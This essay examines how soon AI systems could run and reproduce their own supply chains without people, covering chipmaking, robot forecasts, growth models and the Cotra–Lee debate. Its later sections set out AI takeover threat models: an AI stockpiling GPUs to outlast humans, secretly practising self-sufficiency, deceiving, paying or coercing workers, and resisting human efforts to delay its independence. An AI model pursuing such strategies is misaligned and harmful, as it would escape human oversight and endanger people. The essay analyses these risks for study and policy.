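Suppose a 100-tonne factory has 95% closure by mass, so each copy needs 5 tonnes of imports. Ten doublings would produce 1,023 new factories and use 5,115 tonnes of imports, about 51 times the mass of the original factory. If the deliveries stop, the factory can't complete any copies, even though it can still make 95% of each one's mass.

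The imported 5% would probably include the parts that are hardest to make, because a designer would start with the easy ones. Raising closure to 99.9% would cut the imports to 100 kilograms per copy, but 100 kilograms of bare silicon is enough for about 68,000 processors the size of Nvidia's H100. *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls near-100% closure of matter, energy and information the most critical issue for self-replication.

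Chips are a poor choice for local production because the equipment is far heavier than the product. Freitas and Merkle describe a chip-making machine that weighs several tonnes and contains a few ounces of chips, a ratio of about 35,000 to one. A small factory would have to build all that equipment to make parts that would fit in a suitcase.

### From quartz to server

An AI chip passes through several industries on its way to a data centre.

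| Stage | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Purification | Furnaces turn quartz into silicon. Chemical plants refine it to at least 99.9999999% purity. | Carbon, hydrogen chloride and a great deal of electricity |
| Wafer | A machine slowly pulls a single crystal out of molten silicon. Others saw and polish it into discs 300 millimetres wide. | Five companies that make most of the world's wafers |
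| Wafer processing | A chip factory, or fab, builds billions of transistors and their wiring on each chip. | Mostly TSMC of Taiwan, for the most advanced AI chips |
| Memory | Other fabs make memory chips and stack them. | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Packaging | Machines mount the processor and the memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring. | An insulating film that comes mostly from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto |
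| Server | Factories add circuit boards, power supplies, network cards and cooling. | Thousands of suppliers |

Even the first stages of chipmaking have weak points. The silicon is melted in crucibles of exceptionally pure quartz, and much of the world's supply of this quartz comes from mines around one town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. The mines closed for a couple of weeks in 2024 after Hurricane Helene.

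Wafer processing takes longest. One machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and another shines a pattern onto it. Others wash away the exposed film, etch the material underneath, add new layers and check the result. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times. Processing takes 400 to 1,400 steps, depending on the product, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips, according to a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association. The work uses up to 300 materials and more than 50 kinds of specialised equipment. If each of 1,000 steps ruined one wafer in 1,000, the fab would lose 63% of its wafers.

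Lithography, the step that shines the pattern onto the wafer, requires the most complicated equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for the finest patterns. Inside each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into a hot gas that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Glass would absorb this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors, which only the German company Zeiss makes. The machine has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML has about 5,000 suppliers.

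A fab also needs many machines of other kinds. Intel has said its typical fab contains about 1,200 production machines and 1,500 pieces of equipment for air, water, gases and power. The finished chips then become part of a much larger assembly. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said one rack of 72 GPUs had 600,000 parts.

Counting companies somewhat exaggerates the problem, because many suppliers exist as a result of firms specialising and competing, and a system that made only one kind of chip could do without some of them. But it would still need the processes those companies carry out. The Boston Consulting Group report estimated that making each region's chip supply chain self-sufficient would cost at least a trillion dollars in total, even with people available to do the work.

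### Who looks after the machines in a fab?

In a leading chip factory in 2026, people rarely carry wafers. Vehicles on ceiling rails move sealed boxes of up to 25 wafers between machines, software routes each box, and robot arms load the wafers. Other software adjusts the machines after each batch. The factory can therefore make chips for hours with hardly anyone on the production floor.

Chipmaking equipment still needs people. TSMC expected its first three fabs in Arizona to create about 6,000 jobs. Many of these workers service the machines or work out why results have drifted. Etching, for example, leaves residue in the chamber and wears away its inner parts. After a few thousand wafers, technicians have to open and clean the chamber, replace the worn parts, restore the vacuum and run test wafers before production can resume. Equipment makers also send their own specialists. ASML said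 installing one of its newest lithography machines takes 250 engineers about six months.

Robots have begun to do some of this servicing. In December 2024 the equipment maker Lam Research introduced Dextro, a robot arm on a mobile base that fits worn parts, tightens bolts precisely and cleans chamber walls. A technician moves it into place and supervises it, so it would rank at about Level 2 on the scale that Microsoft's researchers use for data centres. Samsung reportedly wants a fab without production workers by 2030. Such a fab might still employ maintenance staff, and the factories that make its spare parts would still have workers.

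### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Some of what these workers know isn't in any manual. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and his usual examples were skills such as riding a bicycle. In a fab, it might be an engineer's sense that a pump sounds wrong or that a certain machine needs a few extra test wafers after cleaning.

Intel's experience shows that chip production can depend heavily on details nobody has identified. In the 1980s, when the company moved a manufacturing process from one factory to another, engineers at the new site often adjusted it or used different equipment. The new factory then tended to produce a smaller share of working chips, sometimes for a long time. Intel responded with its "Copy Exactly!" policy, which C. J. McDonald described in the company's technical journal in 1998. Engineers had to duplicate everything that might affect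 the process, down to the lengths of pipes and cables, unless this was impossible or a change had an overwhelming benefit. New factories then matched the old ones much sooner.

Intel had the written instructions, the money and the original engineers, but still couldn't predict which details mattered. A machine with only the instructions would have the same problem. But Intel's policy of copying a working fab exactly succeeded without anyone explaining those details. Robots that could measure and copy a working fab closely enough might not need to understand everything about it, as long as they could obtain the same equipment.

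TSMC's move to Arizona is a more recent example. In July 2023 the company postponed production at its first fab there from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan, and had already trained hundreds of American engineers at its Taiwanese fabs. In October 2024 the head of its US business said that the new fab's share of working chips was about four percentage points higher than that of comparable fabs in Taiwan. TSMC was able to transfer its knowledge to Arizona, but doing so took years and required people who already had that knowledge.

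AI systems might learn some of it faster. Fabs record large amounts of data from their machines, and once one AI system has learned to recognize a failing pump, its copies can do the same. The systems would still have to learn the physical skills while experienced people were there to correct them, or ruin many wafers learning by trial and error.

### Would simpler technology be enough?

Machines that had to support themselves might not need the best chips, and older chips are far easier to make. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and a fab of that time used ordinary lamps for lithography. By 2021 Sam Zeloof, a student in New Jersey, had made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage. He used second-hand equipment and bought his wafers and chemicals, so he was far from self-sufficient, but he didn't need ASML or its 5,000 suppliers.

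Older chips provide far less computing power. Intel's first Pentium, from 1993, could do at most about 60 million calculations a second and used about 15 watts. An H100 can do about a million billion, at lower precision, and uses 700 watts. Matching one H100 would take about 17 million Pentiums and 250 megawatts, enough power for a small city.

If slow answers are acceptable, the system could use a smaller model. A language model with 8 billion parameters does about 16 billion calculations for each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. A single Pentium would need about four and a half minutes per token, and the model would fill roughly 4,000 memory chips from the same period. That is fast enough for an AI to write a repair plan, but too slow to steer a robot's hand. Running more chips in parallel would speed it up, but more chips would fail and need repair.

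*Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) describes a design process for a lunar machine that starts with a list of local materials, then works out how to extract and purify them and 3D print the major components. Alex Ellery of Carleton University in Canada has proposed vacuum tubes for the electronics of such machines, because they need only simple materials and much less precision than chips. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 tubes. It could do 5,000 additions a second, used about 150 kilowatts and lost a tube every day or two. Tubes could run a simple controller, but they could not practically run even a small language model.

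Unlike computers, cells make all their own parts, but people have found it very hard to compute with cells or their molecules. In 2011 Lulu Qian and Erik Winfree at the California Institute of Technology built a circuit from 130 strands of DNA that took several hours to calculate the square root of a whole number up to 15, rounded down. The human brain computes extremely well on about 20 watts, but nobody knows how to load an existing AI model into neurons. Laboratory cultures of neurons also depend on people to feed them and on ordinary chips to read their signals.

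Freitas and Merkle put their hopes in machines that would build things atom by atom. They describe a design for an arm of about 4 million atoms that could, in theory, place its own mass in atoms in four seconds. The arm would weigh only about 50 times as much as its average part, so the problem of heavy equipment making tiny products would almost disappear. But nobody has built such an arm, and chemists have long disputed whether it could work.

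Mixing old and new technology looks more practical. A motor controller or a temperature sensor needs only a few thousand transistors, so machines could make these in a simple fab and keep a stockpile of modern GPUs for the AI. Robots and power equipment would then have a lasting supply of basic electronics, but the AI would still depend on GPUs that the simple fab couldn't replace.

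## How soon could AI systems do without people, and does depending on them restrain AI?

AI systems can't do without people today, and forecasts of when that might change range from within five years to never. As long as AI systems depend on people, an AI that killed everyone would probably destroy itself too. But this dependence gives people only limited protection, because an AI could take control without killing the people it needs, and companies are already trying to automate the work those people do.

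### Two forecasts

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She meant that if a plague killed every human in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep operating and growing for centuries.

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, expects it to take much longer. In a 2026 debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, he gave it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%.

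They disagree less about AI than these numbers suggest. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. His doubts are about the physical world, where he has seen promising machines spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The robots worked well and the company has grown a great deal, but most places still don't have them. He suspects that repairs, the need for human help and thin profit margins held them back. He expects that once someone has a humanoid robot that can do what a person can, building 100 million to a billion affordable ones will take another 10 to 20 years.

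Cotra expects a much shorter delay. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology works. The industry is lightly regulated and its workers like new tools, and an AI company could take over a supplier's work if the supplier automated too slowly.

Companies have far more reason to automate chip factories than lunch deliveries. But AI also depends on mines, ports and pump factories, whose profits may be closer to those of Starship, the delivery robot company.

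### Do robots lack minds or bodies?

Cotra thinks the main reason humanoid robots are not very useful yet is that the AI controlling them isn't good enough. If she is right, better software could make thousands of existing robots useful almost at once.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, agrees that a capable mind can do a lot with crude hands. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. People with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, can farm and weld.

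Lee and Rodney Brooks both think current robot hands are far worse than human ones. One way to test this is to let a skilled person control the robot. If the person can do the job, the body is good enough and the robot's own software is the problem. 1X's robot NEO was slow to fetch a bottle even with a person in control, so software is probably not the only problem.

However, Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned other machines to have bigger knobs. He worries more about repairs. A human body can work for decades, whereas a robot might need to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

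By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker costing $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of non-stop work. It saves about $5,000 a week. If it works at half a person's speed, it saves $2,500, and a weekly trip to the factory could easily cost more than that.

But profit matters only while people are deciding whether to buy robots. To survive without people, AI systems would need robots that could repair each other faster than they broke down. If each robot broke down once a week and needed a day of another robot's time, repairs would take up about a seventh of the robots' working time. That would be wasteful but bearable as long as spare parts lasted. Lee himself says that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could manage with robots that broke down every week. High repair costs are therefore mainly a reason to expect companies to build robots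 slowly.

### The last 1% of tasks

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest. For example, a robot bolted to a factory floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid but needs somebody to bring it parts. His other examples are climbing telephone poles to replace cables and crawling under buildings to connect them. He says Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but the remaining errors took far longer to remove than people expected.

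Cotra expects robots to follow the path of software. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with specialised methods. Later, language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time because their training covered so many kinds of text. She thinks general-purpose robots will similarly take over the remaining physical tasks, including those at the thousands of obscure suppliers for whom nobody would bother to design a special robot.

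Binder argues that a few tasks that only people can do would barely slow an automated economy. If people still had to do one task in 20, all workers could move to those tasks, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. He thinks someone would probably have automated the last tasks by then.

His argument works for economic growth but not for Cotra's milestone, which assumes that everyone is dead. An economy could be 20 times its present size and still stop if nobody was left to do the one task in twenty that still needed people. To survive, the AI would have to do even the last 1% of the work itself or find a way to do without it.

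### Can AI learn what workers know?

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but their machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of the workers' knowledge isn't written down.

Cotra gives two reasons AI might do better. Companies will have trained AI systems on this work while the experts were still there, because automating it is profitable. And future systems may learn quickly enough to start badly, read the manuals and improve by trial and error.

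Lee isn't sure that automation would be so profitable. A factory that already runs day and night might not make chips much faster without its workers, so the owner would save only their wages. Cotra replies that the larger gain would come from building more factories, since AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that their number is limited by a shortage of expertise, which is hard to automate for the same reason it is hard to teach.

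TSMC's slow but successful move to Arizona gives some support to both. An AI that had worked beside experienced staff for several years would be much better prepared than the survivors in Lee's example, who had never worked in a chip factory. Much therefore depends on how widely companies use AI and robots in their factories before those factories have to run without staff.

### Routes that bypass robots

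AI systems might not need humanoid robots. Cotra thinks systems far more intelligent than people could direct laboratory research and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She imagines that AI might eventually run inside something like bacteria, which could multiply within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades. He notes that aeroplanes surpass birds in some ways, yet engineers are nowhere near building a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Self-healing bodies may be similarly hard to engineer.

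A reader who commented on *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay by the research organisation Forethought, proposed using engineered insects to build ordinary factories. Fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days, so engineered relatives might multiply quickly and then merge into larger "biorobots" that could do the building. Flies show that fast replication is physically possible, but nobody knows how to make them merge or build anything. An AI would also still need chips until it found something else to run on.

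This route is the hardest to forecast because it depends on inventions nobody has made. Cotra says she can't confidently give it a very low probability. Anyone who expects superintelligent AI to invent radically new technology within a few years should expect self-sufficiency sooner than they would judging by today's robots.

### How fast could an automated economy grow?

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace those workers, and the robots and their factories double in number about once a year. Finally, tiny machines copy themselves in days or weeks.

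Binder reached a similar figure for the second stage by a different method. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium, for example, might list the electricity, ore and machining used to make it. Von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy described this way can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

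Binder applied this to the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and replaced human workers with robots and computers. He found that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for the time to build factories. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed the result, because they are a small part of total production.

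At a constant growth rate g, the doubling time is

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, a more technical version of the analysis, Binder considers faster construction and cheaper production methods. His central estimate for g rises to between 1 and 2 a year, which gives a doubling time of four to eight months.

These speed limits apply to an economy that is already automated. Binder expects that, starting from today's economy, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* objected that solar power would need much more than four hours of battery storage and that there isn't enough oil for an economy ten times as large. Binder accepts that oil would run short, but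 thinks an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power could still double in about two years.

None of this gives a date for self-sufficiency. Binder starts by assuming that AI can do all human cognitive work, and says nobody knows whether that will happen in 2030 or 2050. Dividing the economy into 402 industries also hides small gaps. If robots could make everything in a chip factory except one valve, the problem would barely show in the tables, but the factory would eventually stop.

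Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo forecasts much slower progress. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, including self-repair, energy supply and self-replication. He concludes that at the current level of technology, AI would probably need more than a century to acquire them all without human help.

That estimate is weak evidence, because it came from chatbots. Yamakawa asked versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to rate the difficulty of each technology from 1 (months to a few years) to 5 (possibly over a century). In four of the five sets of ratings, the task became harder as human help decreased. The fifth, from Gemini, showed the reverse, with most of the technologies rated easiest for AI working alone in space, although an earlier set from Gemini had matched the others. Yamakawa warns against trusting the predictions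 too much.

### From today's robots to 100 million

Companies are making humanoid robots much faster than they did a year ago, but published counts differ widely. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives about 19,100 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, while Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives nearly 25,000. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, quotes the head of a Chinese industry body as saying that China alone shipped more than 40,000. The counts may use different definitions of "humanoid".

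Counterpoint Research reports 16,000 humanoid robot installations worldwide in 2025 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*) and projects more than 50,000 for 2026 (*Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026*, 2026). The 2026 total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Growth from 16,000 to 50,000 in a year would mean that output is doubling about every seven months.

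Such a pace rarely lasts, so suppose that output doubles only once a year from 50,000 in 2026 and that every robot keeps working. After n more years, the total number of robots is

50,000 × (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)

This passes 100 million, the lower end of Lee's range, in 2036. The table shows how the date changes with the assumptions. One row uses IDC's (2026) forecast of 510,000 robots a year by 2030 and assumes the same growth rate after that.

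| Assumptions | Target | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Output doubles yearly, robots never wear out | 5 million | 2032 |
| Output doubles yearly, robots never wear out | 100 million | 2036 |
| Output doubles yearly, each robot lasts one year | 100 million | 2037 |
| Output grows at IDC's forecast rate, robots never wear out | 100 million | 2038 |
| Output doubles yearly, but only 18% of robots are useful | 100 million | 2039 |
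| Output doubles yearly, each robot lasts one week | 100 million | 2043 |

The first two dates are close to Cotra's five and ten years, but this doesn't confirm her forecast. The calculation assumes that output keeps doubling for ten years or more, which requires enough buyers. In 2036, factories would make about 51 million robots, which would cost $1.5 trillion at $30,000 each. Customers will pay that only for robots that do valuable work.

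Most current robots don't do such work. Entertainment, performance, data production and research accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. Manufacturing made up 13% and warehouses and logistics 5%, together the 18% in the table. That figure overstates how many robots do such work, since IT之家 reports that factory and logistics uses were still at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter. Most of the growth came from robots serving the public in places like theme parks and shops.

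WAM cites a different firm's finding that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70% of shipments. The two findings may be compatible if "commercial" includes robots that greet customers.

How long robots last appears to have little effect on when the fleet reaches 100 million, unless they wear out very quickly. Robots that lasted a year would delay that date by only a year, because most robots in a rapidly growing fleet are new. But keeping 100 million in service would then require 100 million replacements a year, slightly more than the world's annual output of motor vehicles. If robots lasted a week and nobody could repair them, factories would have to make 5.2 billion a year, so the date in the last row is a calculated result rather than a realistic forecast.

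How soon AI systems could do without people also depends on how many robots they would need. Cotra speaks of millions of bodies for an AI civilisation of reasonable size, while Lee imagines robots working throughout something like today's economy. The smaller number is plausible because AI systems wouldn't need restaurants, schools or most shops. But nobody has worked out how small an industrial base could be and still make every part it needs.

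### How many people would AI still need?

AI could become much less dependent on people before becoming fully independent. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people, and Lee didn't dispute that.

The number of people needed to keep AI systems running and the skill those people need can fall separately. If workers followed an AI's instructions through earpieces, the AI would supply the expertise, so almost anyone could do the jobs that don't take manual skill. Lee thinks this might be possible a decade or more before robots can affordably do everything people do, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

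Cotra asked whether a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee said no, because the jobs are spread around the world. Even if a robot in a Chilean mine can do 99% of the work, somebody still has to be there to do the rest.

Suppose, for illustration, that 50,000 mines, power stations, ports and factories each need one person on hand day and night. With normal working hours and holidays, it takes about five people to cover each post, or 250,000 in total, even if each has little to do. If the sites could wait a week for help, each travelling crew could cover many sites, and the total might fall to tens of thousands. An AI that could tolerate long delays would therefore need fewer people than a business does.

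The number of people needed also depends on how long the AI has to last. It would need grid operators within days but might not need chipmakers for years. Turyshev's orbital design needed only 14 to 60 technicians for a gigawatt of computing, but it relied on regular deliveries from Earth. Suppliers employ most of the people AI depends on.

Nobody has properly counted the people AI systems depend on. Cotra would like someone to record which steps people still do across the whole chain of production, from mines to data centres.

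### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee were asked what they would look for in the next two or three years. Cotra would expect a longer wait for robots if:

- general-purpose robot software stopped improving
- robots of any kind failed to take over more of the work of making chips and power
- robot hands turned out to be bad because nobody knows how to build good ones, and not just because good ones don't yet pay

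Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if:

- the number of humanoids rose rapidly, even if they weren't very good
- their abilities, cost and ease of repair improved faster than he expects
- companies used them to replace a growing share of workers, without keeping people for the awkward parts

If companies made few humanoid robots, Lee would take that as a sign that people remained essential, even if other robots improved. Cotra would count progress by specialised robots too.

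Shipments are one of the things Lee said to watch, and their rise during 2026 is some evidence against his forecast. There is much less evidence on repairs, because manufacturers don't publish failure rates. AgiBot, the largest maker by most counts, says in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) that building a prototype and setting up long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges".

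### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

The research group AI Impacts argues that AI has a reason to keep people alive as long as it needs them. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, compared losing a conflict with a highly capable AI to everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied that the AI would then lose too, because nobody would be left to run the power stations or make new chips.

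This accurately describes today's systems. An ordinary power grid would probably fail within weeks without its staff. AI Impacts considers four objections about more advanced systems.

AI Impacts argues that even if an AI were clever enough to work out how to do everything itself, it couldn't be sure of that without trying, so it would be risking its future on untested skills. A robot would have to learn each trade even if its hands were perfect.

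The AI could practise first, but people would notice it making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

An AI might also force or persuade skilled workers to help until it could replace them. AI Impacts thinks this would be difficult, because the AI would need all the relevant people to cooperate, and they are scattered across many countries.

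Finally, the AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts accepts this possibility and notes that some people commit murder-suicide. However, an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize the world's resources, and seizing resources is a common explanation of why an AI might kill everyone.

The argument also assumes that the AI judges its own abilities correctly. An overconfident AI could cause its own failure by mistake. Today's agents make smaller errors of this kind. In tests by Fu and colleagues, they often declared a repair finished when it would fail at the next restart.

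A reader commenting on the post agrees that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but asks for how long. The reader argues that AI Impacts overstates the difficulties because it never imagines being the AI and trying to solve them, and so misses obvious partial fixes.

The comment doesn't list these fixes, but some are easy to find. AI Impacts says GPUs last about five to seven years, but an AI that needed only a small part of its hardware could last much longer. It could stockpile GPUs, switch most of them off, move to a smaller model and run on private hydroelectric or solar power. This wouldn't make it self-sufficient, but it might give it ten years or more to learn how to make chips. It would still need working robots at the start, and power that didn't depend on the grid.

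### Keeping only the people it needs

Even if the argument is correct, it shows only that an AI shouldn't kill everyone. Tens of millions of workers are less than 1% of the world's population. They would need food and medicine, so the AI would also have a reason to spare many farmers and doctors, but the argument gives no reason to spare billions of other people.

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take and keep control of the world while people still did essential physical work. Human rulers have always depended on the people they rule. An AI in that position might pay, deceive or threaten people. She also warns that AI could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what it needs, perhaps in secret.

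The number of people needed also matters. To control tens of millions of workers in many countries, an AI would need something like a government. If it needed only hundreds or thousands, it might be able to rely on prisoners or willing helpers. Cotra considers this a much more serious danger, and it could arise years before robots could do everything.

People can use an AI's dependence on them to restrain it only if they can refuse to work. Power station staff could cut off a data centre, but they would have to know that something was wrong and agree to act. Shutting down a whole grid to stop an AI running in many places would also cut off hospitals and water pumps. The ability to refuse is therefore most useful where people can disconnect AI without disconnecting everyone else.

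### Automation that needs no plot

AI Impacts expects people to notice an AI that practised running its own supply chain. But companies want AI to do this work. If a chipmaker uses AI to run its factory and robots to service the machines, the AI practises openly and with the chipmaker's approval, so people might see nothing unusual even by the time it could manage without them.

AI's dependence on people would therefore shrink even if no AI wanted it to. Binder expects strong competition to keep the process going. If one country banned the robots, another could allow them and become much richer. He thinks regulators could slow the process but would struggle to stop it.

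Yamakawa suggests that people could use their physical abilities as a bargaining chip and deliberately delay the technologies that would make AI independent. He warns that an AI that wanted to survive might resist, and that the delay could make people and AI enemies. A delay would probably have to cover only a few hard-to-replace stages, such as making lithography machines. But the companies and countries that control those stages would have to keep giving up large profits.

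People could also lose influence over each other. The computer scientist David Duvenaud told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them. Binder compares a fully automated country to a state funded by oil, whose rulers don't depend on taxpayers and can often ignore them. In such a country, the machines' owners could stop needing everyone else, even if the AI did only what they told it to.

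It may also be hard to tell when AI no longer needs people. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs, and nobody knows whether those people are replaceable. The most direct test would be to ask an AI to reproduce itself and everything it runs on without human help. AI Impacts calls that an obviously dangerous request, because an AI that passed the test would no longer need people.
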